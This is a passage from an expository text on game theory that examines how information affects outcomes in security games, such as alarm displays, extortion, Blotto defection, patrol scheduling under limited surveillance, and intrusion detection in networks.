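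In a finite zero-sum game, a short extra step repairs the argument. The value of such a game is the most that a player can guarantee against every strategy the opponent might choose. If some strategy guaranteed the defender 0.5 before the new meter arrived, the same strategy guarantees 0.5 afterwards, however the attacker responds to the news. The value cannot have fallen. (Pęski's full theorem needs more work because it also identifies every other case in which a player can be sure of doing no worse.)

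In a general-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff can exceed the amount it can guarantee. The difference depends on the opponent choosing actions that benefit the player, and the opponent may stop choosing them when the player's information changes.

### Splitting bins and reducing noise

Splitting every bin in two is a refinement, because anyone who sees the narrow bins can work out the wide ones. The wide display is therefore a garbling of the narrow one. In a zero-sum game, splitting the bins that the defender sees never lowers the game's value to the defender.

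Displays with different numbers of bins are often impossible to rank. Suppose V2 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.94 and 1.06, and the operator has to answer a yes-or-no question about it from a display with equal bins. The table gives the best possible rate of correct answers:

| Display | "Is V2 above 1.00?" | "Is V2 above 1.02?" |
|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 100% | 83% |
| Three bins | 83% | 100% |
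| Four bins | 100% | 92% |
| Six bins | 100% | 100% |

The two-bin display has its edge at 1.00, which suits the first question, and the three-bin display has edges at 0.98 and 1.02, which suits the second. Going from two bins to four cannot hurt, and here it helps, but four bins are still worse than three for the second question because none of their edges is at 1.02. Six bins refine both the two-bin and the three-bin display, so they are at least as good as either in every zero-sum game. In tests with 5, 10 and 20 bins, the value will move in one direction, but with 5, 6 and 7 it may go up and down.

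Noise added to an existing reading works the same way. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel note that, for normally distributed errors, a noisier reading is a garbling of a more precise one. A meter with a standard deviation of 0.003 becomes equivalent to one with 0.005 if the operator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.004, since 0.003² + 0.004² = 0.005². Replacing the worse meter with the better one therefore cannot lower the defender's value.

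Noise garbles a binned display if it is added after binning, but not if it is added to the voltage beforehand, because the reading then depends on where in the bin the voltage lies. This is why a little noise could make repeated readings of a binned display more informative in the earlier voltage example.

### How much the value can change

The ordering gives the direction of a change but not its size. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove a bound on the size for zero-sum games. If no payoff is larger than M in absolute terms, then

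|value under μ − value under ν| ≤ M × ‖μ − ν‖,

where μ and ν are two information structures and ‖μ − ν‖ is their total variation distance. For finite structures, this distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each combination of state and observations. It runs from 0 to 2.

For the proof, suppose the value to player 1 is higher under μ than under ν. Player 1 uses its optimal strategy for μ, and player 2 uses its optimal strategy for ν. With these strategies, player 1 gets at least the value of the game under μ when the game is played under μ, and at most the value of the game under ν when it is played under ν. The gap between the two values is therefore no larger than the gap between the payoffs from this pair of strategies under μ and under ν. Since the strategies are the same in both cases, only the probabilities differ, and each difference in probability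 is multiplied by a payoff of at most M.

Removing the faulty relay from the alarm gives an example. With a 10% chance of an intruder, the probabilities are:

| | Intruder, alarm | Intruder, silence | No intruder, alarm | No intruder, silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the relay | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Without the relay | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The differences add up to 0.22. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, removing the relay is worth at most 0.22.

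The simple bound is often loose. If a display changes from volts to percentages, the total variation distance is 2 although the operator learns exactly the same things. Gensbittel and colleagues give the tightest possible bound, which compares the structures after garbling them to make them as similar as possible. The largest gain to player 1 in any zero-sum game from moving from u to v is

min over q1, q2 of ‖q1.u − v.q2‖,

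again with payoffs between −1 and 1. For finite structures this is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve. In the alarm example the answer is 0.10, less than half the simple bound. A decision problem that reaches it pays the operator 1 for responding to an intruder and −1 for missing one, and pays 1/3 for correctly staying calm and −1/3 for a false alarm. The operator then averages 0.30 without the relay and 0.20 with it. The limit of 0.10 also holds when there is an attacker with its own observations, provided that the alarm's errors are independent of what the attacker sees.

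Gensbittel and colleagues also bound how much any change in what the players observe can affect the value of the game. If the probabilities of the states are fixed and the most likely state has probability p, the value can change by at most 2(1 − p). When the only unknown is whether an intruder is present, which happens 10% of the time, the limit is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also find that, under suitable independence conditions, the most a signal can be worth rises when the opponent is better informed and falls when the player already has another signal.

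#### Ever finer bins

The total variation distance between a binned display of a continuously varying voltage and an exact reading is 2, however many bins the display has. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel consider displays that divide a range into equal bins, first 2, then 4, then 8 and so on. Each display refines the one before, and the displayed midpoint approaches the true value. But a display with finitely many bins can show only finitely many numbers, and the voltage almost never equals one of them exactly. The two observation models therefore put all their probability on different outcomes, which puts them at the maximum distance of 2. The bound then allows a change of up to 2M, which is no restriction, since payoffs between −M and M can never differ by more.

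In any one game with finitely many actions, the value still approaches that of the exact reading as the bins get finer, because fine enough bins can approximate any strategy that uses the exact reading. How fine they have to be depends on the game, so a modeller cannot choose one bin width that is good enough for every game. For example, if the payoff depends on whether the fourth decimal place of the voltage is odd, a display with bins 0.001 wide is useless.

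Einy, Haimanko and colleagues prove a similar continuity result using another measure of distance, which compares the events a player can recognise. Their result does not settle the question of fine bins either, because at any bin width some events depend on digits the display omits.

Gensbittel and colleagues show that adding signals for both players can also fail to converge. They build a long chain of signals in which only the first depends directly on the state, and give them alternately to the two players. However many signals each player already has, adding more changes the value of some game by at least a fixed amount. They have proved only that this amount is at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but they suspect it is much larger.

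Their result for nearly perfect sensors is more reassuring. Suppose each player is at least 99.9% sure of the true state at least 99.9% of the time. The value of any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1 is then within 0.02 of its value when both players see the state perfectly and know that they do. Assuming perfect sight is therefore a reasonable simplification in such a game.

### Extortion, where seeing less can pay

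In this general-sum game, an attacker can demand money from a defender. Making a demand costs the attacker 1. If the defender agrees, the defender gives the attacker 4. If the defender refuses, the attacker carries out its threat, which costs the defender 10 and gains the attacker nothing.

A defender who sees the demand pays, because paying means losing 4 and refusing means losing 10. The attacker expects this and makes the demand, so the attacker ends up with 3 and the defender loses 4.

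Suppose instead that the defender cannot see whether the attacker has made a demand. It can still send money, but only as a standing transfer that the attacker receives in either case. The payoffs, with the attacker's first, are:

| | Defender pays | Defender does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker demands | 3, −4 | −1, −10 |
| Attacker does not demand | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the defender does, the attacker is better off by 1 if it makes no demand. The defender can work this out, so it pays nothing and loses nothing. Being able to see demands leaves the defender worse off by 4.

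The defender would like to promise to ignore all demands, but once a demand arrives, it would lose 10 by keeping the promise instead of 4. The best it can guarantee is a loss of 4, whether or not it sees demands. It does better when it can't see them only because the attacker then has no reason to make one. Bertschinger and colleagues describe the same pattern in games where moving first is an advantage and the second player does worse by seeing the first player's move. They show that almost any game can have a negative value of information at the margin, unless the modeller restricts how the game's parameters may change.

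More information may also help up to a point and then hurt. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can buy a chance of learning the other's move. Small amounts of information help the buyer. Beyond a threshold, the opponent switches to a safer strategy to avoid being exploited, and the buyer's payoff falls. The buyer would prefer to commit to ignoring what it learns, but it cannot.

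#### What the example depends on

The harm arises because the attacker knows the defender can see. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games. If both cases are part of one larger game, a player cannot be worse off when only that player's information improves.

The extortion game shows how this works. Suppose the defender can see demands with probability w, and the attacker knows w but not which kind of defender it faces. By making a demand instead of staying silent, the attacker gains 3 from a defender who sees it and loses 1 against one who does not, whether or not the latter pays. On average it gains

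3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1,

so it makes demands only if w is above 1/4. Below that, both kinds of defender lose nothing. Above it, the defender who cannot see expects a demand and pays anyway, so both kinds lose 4. At no value of w does the sighted defender do worse than the blind one. What hurts defenders is a rise in w, such as a public announcement that all of them have installed a system for receiving messages.

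The example also depends on the attacker's motives. If the attacker gained 2 from causing the damage, it would be worth making a demand even against a defender who never pays. At equilibrium, the attacker would make demands 40% of the time, the blind defender would pay half the time, and its average loss would be 4, the same as if it could see. If the attacker cared only about the defender's losses, the game would be zero-sum. The blind defender would pay to avoid losing 10, and would again lose 4.

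*Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. Roughly, the game must have a single outcome that is best for all players, and games between attackers and defenders seldom do.

### Small changes that cause jumps

In general-sum games, payoffs can also jump after a tiny change in what a player observes. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove this with an example in which a number x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The first player sees only which of three bins contains x and tries to choose a number as close to x as possible. The second player sees nothing and also chooses a number. Its target is 0 if the first player chose exactly 0, and 1 otherwise, and its penalty is the square of its distance from the target.

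If the bin edges are at −1/2 and 1/2, the middle bin is centred on 0, so the first player chooses 0 half the time. The second player can do no better than choose 1/2, which gives that player a cost of 1/4.

If the edges move outward slightly, to −1/2 − 1/(8m) and 1/2 + 1/(4m) for some large m, the centre of the middle bin becomes 1/(16m), so the first player never chooses exactly 0. The second player can then safely choose 1, and its cost is 0. As m grows, the total variation distance between the two information structures shrinks towards zero, but the second player's cost stays at 0 instead of approaching 1/4. For m = 100 the distance is 0.00375. In a zero-sum game with the same maximum cost of 4, such a change could move the value by at most 0.015.

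The jump occurs because the second player's cost depends on whether a number is exactly zero. The example disproves a general rule, but few real operators face such a cost, so the danger it describes is unlikely. The same is true of an example in the 2022 paper by Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, where perfect information for both sides raises each side's cost from 1/6 to 2. Each side incurs a penalty of 2 if the other exactly matches an unknown number, which neither can do by guessing but both do once they know the number.

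### Troops who learn their own odds

In a more realistic case, people may refuse to carry out an attack. In Colonel Blotto games, two generals divide their troops among battlefields. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) uses a version with two battlefields, N_a attacking troops and N_d defending troops. Each defending soldier can capture one attacker, and the attacking general wins a battlefield if at least one attacker gets through. The defending general gets 1 for holding both battlefields, 0 for holding one and −1 for losing both.

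In the game Mott and colleagues study, attacking soldiers defect if they think their chance of capture is above a threshold θ. All the soldiers know how both generals have divided their troops among the battlefields. The paper compares soldiers who don't know which battlefield they will be sent to, and so judge by the average chance of capture, with soldiers who do know and judge by the chance of capture there.

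Suppose four attackers face two defenders. One attacker goes left and three go right, with one defender on each side. Two of the four would be captured, so the average risk is 1/2. If soldiers defect when their risk exceeds θ = 0.4, those who know only the average all defect, and the defending general holds both battlefields. If they instead know the risk on their own battlefield, the attacker on the left faces certain capture and defects, but the three on the right each face a risk of 1/3, so they attack and win that battlefield.

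Local odds can also help the defending general. Suppose θ is 0.6, three attackers go left against both defenders, and one goes right unopposed. The average risk is again 1/2, which is now acceptable, so everyone attacks and the attacking general wins both battlefields. With local odds, the three on the left face a risk of 2/3 and defect, so the defending general wins that battlefield.

The generals choose their allocations with these reactions in mind. Solving the game by the rules of Mott and colleagues gives the defending general's equilibrium payoff:

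| Threshold θ | Soldiers know the average risk | Soldiers know their local odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.33 | 0 |

Mott and colleagues prove that whether telling soldiers their local odds helps or hurts the defending general depends only on how θ compares with N_d/N_a, which is 1/2 in this example. Up to a limit of 1, this ratio is the largest fraction of the attackers that the defenders can capture. If θ is below the ratio, soldiers would refuse that average risk. Learning their local odds can then only lead some of them to attack, which hurts the defending general or makes no difference. If θ is at or above the ratio, soldiers would accept the average risk. Learning their local odds can then only deter some of them, which helps the defending general or makes no difference.

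In a third version, soldiers know only the probabilities with which the generals choose their allocations. Neither this version nor the one with average risks is always better for the defending general. The game may have no equilibrium, because whether soldiers defect depends on the generals' mixed strategies themselves. With two troops on each side, no equilibrium exists for θ from 1/2 up to 2/3.

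The generals' game is zero-sum in all three versions, yet better information on the attacking side can hurt the attacking general. This does not contradict Pęski's theorem, which applies to games with the same payoffs in which a player sees more or less. Here neither general learns anything new. The information goes to soldiers, who follow a fixed rule and want to avoid capture. It affects which orders they will obey, and so changes the payoffs in the generals' game.

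If the soldiers shared their general's aims and chose their actions to further those aims, they would form a team. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that in a zero-sum game between two teams, more information cannot hurt the team that receives it if its members can coordinate through shared random signals. The result does not cover the defenders in Frost and colleagues' capture-the-flag study, because they followed a fixed rule, as Mott's soldiers do.

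## Whether the attacker can see the defender's plan

An attacker may know nothing about the defender's plan, know the probabilities in it, or see what the defender is doing when the attack begins. In the two-gate game, the attacker gained nothing by learning the probabilities but gained by seeing where the guard was.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard can protect either of two targets, worth 1 and 2. An attacker who strikes the unguarded target gains its value, and the defender loses the same amount. A strike on the guarded target yields nothing. If the guard is at the target worth 2 with probability q, the attacker's expected gain is q from striking the target worth 1 and 2(1 − q) from striking the target worth 2. These are equal at q = 2/3, and choosing that q limits the defender's expected loss to 2/3.

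The loss is also 2/3 if the attacker has never watched the guard but works out the equilibrium, in which it attacks the less valuable target with probability 2/3.

Now suppose that the attacker sees the guard's actual position with probability e, and otherwise knows only q. When it sees the guard, it strikes the other target and gains 2 − q on average. The defender's expected loss is

e(2 − q) + (1 − e) × max(q, 2(1 − q)).

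Below q = 2/3, the loss falls as q rises, so the defender never wants a lower q than that. Above 2/3, the loss is 2e + (1 − 2e)q, which rises with q if e is below 1/2 and falls if e is above 1/2. The best choice is therefore q = 2/3 or q = 1, and the best achievable loss is the smaller of 2/3 + 2e/3 and 1:

| Chance e that the attacker sees the guard | Loss if q = 2/3 | Loss if the guard never leaves the greater target |
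|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

Once e passes 1/2, the defender should stop randomising and give up the lesser target. A defender who randomises, believing the attacker can't see the guard, loses an extra 1/3 if the attacker always can. The extra loss is the same if the defender keeps the guard in place for fear of being seen but the attacker never sees the guard.

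### When one plan suits both kinds of attacker

In a general-sum game, the defender's best plan can depend on whether the attacker has studied it. Korzhyk and colleagues asked when a defender who doesn't know this can use the Stackelberg strategy anyway. They proved that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if the attacker strikes only one target and "subsets of schedules are schedules" (SSAS). A schedule is a set of targets that one patrol can cover together, so SSAS means that a patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them.

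The proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies in these games are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. If a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could increase the coverage of all the attacker's favourite targets. SSAS would let the defender trim that coverage so that these targets stayed equally attractive and remained the favourites. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, but each would be better protected, so the defender would gain. The original strategy therefore could not have been optimal.

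Korzhyk and colleagues also show that the Nash equilibria are interchangeable. If each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium, so the defender cannot pick the wrong equilibrium.

The checkpoints at Los Angeles airport satisfy SSAS because each unit covers a single place. Air marshal schedules do not, because marshals must fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as a civilian, but would have to be willing not to intervene if that flight were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe this.

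One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong. A single patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the last two never appeal to the attacker. The payoffs at the first two are:

| | Defender, if covered | Defender, if not | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If the attacker can see the plan, the defender covers the first pair only half the time. Both targets are then worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie in the defender's favor, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker can't see the plan, leaving the pair uncovered can't influence the attacker's choice, so the defender always covers it. The attacker expects this and strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

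Games in which the defender's Stackelberg strategy is not also a Nash strategy seem to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack and schedules that broke the SSAS condition, fewer than 6% of games were of this kind, and none were once there were enough schedules.

#### Several attacks at once

The result fails much more often when the attacker can strike two or three targets, even if SSAS holds. In another of their examples, one guard faces an attacker who strikes two of three targets:

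| | Defender, if covered | Defender, if not | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 6 |
| Target 2 | −9 | −10 | 2 | 4 |
| Target 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The attacker always strikes target 1. If it can't see the defender's plan, the defender does best by keeping the guard at target 1. The attacker's other strike then falls on target 2, and the defender gets −10. If the attacker can see the plan, the guard spends half its time at target 2, which is just enough to make target 3 equally attractive. The second strike moves to target 3, and the defender gets −2. Guarding target 2 hardly reduces the damage of an attack there, so it is worthwhile only if the attacker can see the plan and be deterred by it.

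Korzhyk and colleagues propose a game in which the attacker learns the defender's mixed strategy with probability p_obs, and the defender doesn't know whether the attacker has learned it. The game reduces to the Stackelberg game at p_obs = 1 and to the simultaneous game at p_obs = 0. If a Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy at every value of p_obs. Otherwise, the defender's equilibrium strategy at intermediate values may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy.

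In the three-target example, a small chance of being watched is enough to justify splitting the guard's time as a deterrent. Compared with keeping the guard at target 1, splitting gains the defender 8 if the attacker sees the plan, and loses 0.5 if the attacker doesn't see it and strikes targets 1 and 2 regardless. Splitting is therefore better when 8 p_obs > 0.5 (1 − p_obs), or when p_obs is above 1/17 (about 6%).

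Larger games are harder to solve because the defender can choose from infinitely many distributions. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest limiting the defender to a finite grid of distributions, but expect this approach to scale badly.

### When the attacker slightly misreads a commitment

The follower may also see the leader's commitment with a small error. The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that even slight noise can remove the leader's advantage if the leader commits to a single action. The small game used earlier to illustrate commitment shows why. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are 1, 1 for (a, c); 3, 0 for (a, d); 0, 0 for (b, c); and 2, 1 for (b, d).

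If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the leader picks b, the follower responds with d, and the leader gets 2. The result changes if the follower misreads the action 1% of the time. If both players expected b, a follower who saw "a" would assume it was a misreading and still play d. The leader could then switch to a and get 3, so b cannot be an equilibrium choice, however small the chance of error. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is (a, c), which gives the leader 1, the same as if the follower had seen nothing.

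Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the leader keeps the advantage in mixed strategies. In this game, the leader can play b 99% of the time and a 1% of the time, which gives the follower a reason to pay attention to what it sees. When the follower sees "a", a real a and a misread b are equally likely, and it plays d about 49% of the time. When it sees "b", it plays d. The leader averages 1.99 from either action, and this approaches 2 as the error shrinks.

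The equilibrium with a payoff of 1 still exists alongside this one, so equilibrium reasoning alone doesn't determine whether the advantage remains. Korzhyk and colleagues, who summarise the debate, also cite a 1998 result by Giovanni Maggi that a leader with private information can have the advantage even in pure strategies.

The problem is less serious for a defender whose Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. This defender gains nothing by secretly departing from the plan, so the attacker has no reason to doubt it.

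### Attackers who watch for a limited time

An attacker who watches an airport for 20 days has 20 samples of the checkpoint schedule and must estimate the probabilities behind it. That estimate can be wrong even if every observation is accurate and the defender does nothing to disrupt the surveillance. Researchers disagree about how a defender should respond, largely because they make different assumptions about what such an attacker believes.

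#### Exploiting a bias or planning for the worst

The COBRA algorithm, which James Pita and colleagues published in 2010, draws on psychological research into how people perceive probabilities. With little evidence, people tend to see the options as more equally likely than they are. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, give a formula for this bias, called anchoring: a true probability q among n options appears as

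(1 − δ)q + δ/n,

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias.

In the guard example with δ = 1/2, a guard who is at the greater target 2/3 of the time seems to the attacker to be there only 58% of the time, so the attacker prefers that target. The defender can raise q to 5/6 before the attacker has reason to switch, which halves the loss from 2/3 to 1/3. But an attacker without the bias would then strike the lesser target and gain 5/6.

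Żychowski and Mańdziuk do not assume a particular attacker bias in advance. They train a neural network on past attacks to predict how well each defence will do, and report better results than existing methods on 90 simulated games. In the smallest games, with four targets and one time step, accounting for the bias made little difference. Against attackers with the anchoring bias, an exact method that ignored the bias averaged −0.470, a method that accounted for it −0.468, and the neural network −0.469.

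RECON, an algorithm that Zhengyu Yin and colleagues published in 2011, assumes that the attacker's belief lies within some distance of the defender's real strategy and allows for guards who don't carry out the plan exactly. It searches for a strategy that does well in the worst case.

In a zero-sum game, an attacker who misjudges a fixed plan can only do worse, so the defender needs to allow only for errors in execution. If the guard's true frequency in the two-target example may differ from the plan by 0.05, the defender should aim for q = 0.68, which caps the loss at 0.73.

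Observation errors are more dangerous in general-sum games. In the example with two schedules, the defender covers the first pair exactly half the time to make target 1 just attractive enough. An attacker who slightly overestimates this coverage will strike target 2, which drops the defender's payoff from 9.5 to −2.5. If the attacker's estimate may be wrong by up to 0.05, the defender can reduce coverage to just under 0.45 and still get almost 9.45.

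#### An attacker who updates a belief

An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012), model the surveillance itself. The attacker starts with a belief about the defender's strategy, sees τ of its realised actions and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. If the defender has N possible deployments and the attacker initially gives each the same weight α, its estimate of the probability of a deployment it has seen o times is

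(α + o + 1) / (N(α + 1) + τ).

The defender knows α and τ, and can plan for the mistakes they cause the attacker to make. Suppose one guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99, and α = 0. An attacker with a single observation strikes whichever target it didn't see guarded, and the defender's best payoff is −0.497. With two observations, the attacker may see each target guarded once, in which case it considers them equally protected and strikes the more valuable one. The defender exploits this by guarding that target about 61% of the time, which improves its payoff to −0.469.

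This attacker does worse with more evidence, even though the game is zero-sum and better information can't hurt a player at equilibrium in such a game. The attacker isn't at equilibrium because it doesn't consider why the defender would have chosen a particular plan. An and colleagues warn that a defence tuned this finely could backfire if the estimate of τ is slightly wrong.

They tested the sensitivity on 100 random general-sum games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. The table gives the defender's average loss compared with knowing τ exactly:

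| Observations the attacker makes | Defender assumes 1 | Defender assumes 5 | Defender assumes 10 | Defender uses the Stackelberg strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Even with a poor estimate of τ, the defender usually did better than with the Stackelberg strategy, which assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities. Overestimating τ was safer than underestimating it.

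These gains depend heavily on the attacker's starting belief. The experiments set α = 10 unless stated otherwise, and with five possible deployments this gives the starting belief the weight of 55 observations. An attacker who saw the same target guarded ten times out of ten would still estimate the chance of finding it guarded at 21/65, or 32%. The defender gained less from modelling the attacker's surveillance when the attacker's starting belief was based on a Stackelberg strategy. Results were similar to those from random games when the payoffs came from the system that schedules police dogs at the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, but the attackers were again simulated.

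#### Whether the limits are worth exploiting

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that in a zero-sum game the defender can often ignore the question. They compare the ordinary Stackelberg strategy with the best strategy against an attacker who sees k realised actions and takes their frequencies at face value. If the defender has m guards who can each cover up to d targets, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, their proof limits the advantage of the specialised strategy to

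2 √(ln(mdk + 1)/k) + 2/(mdk + 1).

The Stackelberg strategy guarantees its value whatever the attacker believes, so the defender can safely ignore the limits on surveillance. The specialised strategy can do better only to the extent that sample frequencies differ from the true probabilities, and large differences become unlikely as the sample size k grows.

For one guard who covers one target at a time, the bound is 0.17 after 1,000 observations but 0.88 after 20. Payoffs span a range of only 2, so the bound is not very informative about an attacker who watches for three weeks.

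Blum and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved much. In some games the advantage shrinks no faster than 1/√k, and in others it stays close to 1/2. In the second kind, the defender must be able to cover many targets at once, at least 10 if the attacker makes three observations and more than 92,000 if it makes ten.

The guarantee doesn't extend to general-sum games. In the counterexample, the attacker gains 1 by attacking either of two targets when it is unguarded. The defender gets 1 for a guarded attack on target 1 and loses 1 for an unguarded attack on target 2, and all other payoffs are 0. The Stackelberg strategy guards each target half the time and relies on the attacker to break the tie in favour of target 1. An attacker that sees an odd number of the defender's realised actions never sees the two targets guarded equally often, so it attacks each target half the time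 and the defender averages 0.

Guarding target 1 slightly less than half the time draws a patient attacker there and gives the defender almost 1/2. (The paper has the shift in the opposite direction, which would draw the attacker to target 2.) With a smaller shift, the defender loses less, but the attacker takes longer to notice it. If the guard spends 45% of the time at target 1, the attacker needs about 270 observations to identify the less guarded target with 95% reliability.

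The results of An and colleagues and of Blum and colleagues are compatible. An and colleagues studied general-sum games in which the attacker started with a strong belief and the defender knew what it was. In their sensitivity test, the attacker made at most ten observations. For zero-sum games with so few observations, Blum and colleagues' bound is too loose to rule out large gains.

Korzhyk and colleagues found that the Stackelberg strategy is usually safe even if the attacker sees nothing. An and colleagues disagree because they model the attacker's reasoning differently. Korzhyk's attacker works out the equilibrium without watching, while An's starts from a simple guess that a defender who knows it can exploit.

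The guard example shows the price of exploiting such a guess when it is wrong:

| What the defender assumes about the attacker | Best q | Loss if the assumption is right | Loss if the attacker knows q |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the probabilities | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| It starts from even odds (α = 0) and sees three realised actions | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| It has the anchoring bias with δ = 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
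| It believes in even odds and sees nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Planning for three observations gains the defender at most 0.07 and risks losing 0.11, so it is worthwhile only if the defender is fairly sure of the attacker's habits. The gains are much larger against an attacker who knows almost nothing or has a strong bias. According to Blum and colleagues, the systems for US Coast Guard patrols and metro fare inspection use zero-sum payoffs, so the Stackelberg strategy carries no risk there. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the payoffs in the airport and air marshal systems are not zero-sum, so planners there have more reason to avoid strategies that depend on a tie.

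### When part of the realised action leaks

Most of this work assumes that the attacker can't see the day's deployment. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) relaxes that assumption slightly. Just before striking, the attacker may learn whether one target is guarded, perhaps from an insider or by looking at the site on approach. In one version of the model, each target's status leaks with a known probability. In the other, the attacker chooses which target to watch and learns its status with some probability.

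Their example is a zero-sum game with two guards and four targets. The defender gets 1 if the attacker hits target 1 or 2 while it is guarded and −2 if it is unguarded. The corresponding payoffs for targets 3 and 4 are 2 and −1. Without leakage, the defender guards each of the first two targets with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 0. Which targets are guarded together doesn't affect this payoff as long as these probabilities hold.

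Once the status of target 1 leaks, the combinations matter:

| How the defender combines the targets | Defender's expected payoff if target 1 leaks |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 | −4/3 |
| The same overall frequencies, spread over all six pairs | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always, with target 2 (5/9), target 3 (2/9) or target 4 (2/9) | −1/3 |

Under the first plan, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded. Under the second, the attacker can be less sure of this. The third plan, which is optimal, keeps a guard at target 1 every day, so the attacker learns nothing from the leak. The defender still incurs some loss because only one guard is left for the other three targets. In the two-target example, keeping the guard at the more valuable target also makes observation useless to the attacker.

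Leakage also makes the defender's problem harder to compute. When nothing leaks, the defender needs only the probability of guarding each target, which a standard linear program can optimise quickly. Leakage means the defender also needs the probability of guarding each pair of targets together. Xu and colleagues prove that optimising over the achievable pair probabilities is NP-hard, even when any guard can protect any target. A method that solved this problem could also find the k points in a network with the most links among them, which is known to be NP-hard.

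The problem is easier if only a few targets can leak. A simple algorithm then solves the defender's best-response problem, which standard methods must solve repeatedly. The algorithm tries every combination of leaky targets to guard, each time assigning the remaining guards to the most valuable of the other targets. Its running time grows exponentially only with the number of leaky targets.

### Seeing a configuration or only its probabilities

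*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* compares all three assumptions in a single model. The attacker chooses routes through a network to one or more targets. Depending on the assumption, the attacker sees the complete configuration of sensors on the network's links, only the probabilities with which the defender chooses among configurations, or neither.

In the paper's smallest example, two separate routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while a detected one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. Solving the example under each assumption gives:

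| What the attacker sees | Defender's plan | Attacker's response | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor's position | Sensor on either route | Takes the other route | −1 | 3 |
| Only the probabilities | Each route half the time | Takes both routes | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | Each route half the time | Takes both routes | 0 | 2 |

The defender gains 1 by hiding the sensor's position, and gains nothing more by also hiding the probabilities. More generally, if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the defender does at least as well when the attacker sees the probabilities as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

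Randomising can't help a defender if the attacker sees the chosen configuration before attacking. The defender's expected payoff is then an average of the payoffs each configuration gives when the attacker responds to it, and an average can't exceed the highest of those payoffs.

Hiding the configuration also makes the attacker's problem harder. An attacker who can see the configuration knows the probability p_i that link i detects an intruder, and can give each link the length −log(1 − p_i). The shortest route is then the one most likely to avoid detection, and a standard algorithm finds it quickly.

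Such lengths do not exist in general when the configuration is hidden. Suppose a route has two stages, each with a left and a right branch, and the defender puts perfect sensors on either both left branches or both right branches, with equal probability. Each branch is clear half the time. An attacker who stays on one side gets through half the time, but one who switches sides is always caught. The attacker therefore has to consider whole routes, and the paper proves that finding the best one is NP-hard.

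That result concerns the hardest cases. In networks of up to eight nodes, several shortcuts for the attacker were compared with an exhaustive search. Considering only routes that would be best against one of the possible configurations found the optimum in 53.8% of comparisons. Adding up to eight other promising routes for each target raised this to 99.2%, so in networks of this size the difficulty of computing the best route gives the defender little extra protection.

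## Models in which one player sees everything

In security games with many steps, modellers often let the attacker see the whole state while the defender sees only alerts and other signals. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020) call such games one-sided in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. The intrusion game of Hammar and Stadler has this form, as do many patrol and pursuit games.

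Horák and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the attacker sees everything. A defender can seldom tell how much an attacker has learned, perhaps from an insider, so planning for the worst is prudent. The assumption also makes the game much easier to solve.

In a one-sided game, the attacker knows the state and everything the defender has observed and done. But both players move at once, so the attacker doesn't know what the defender is about to do, and the defender can still gain by randomising.

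### Beliefs about beliefs

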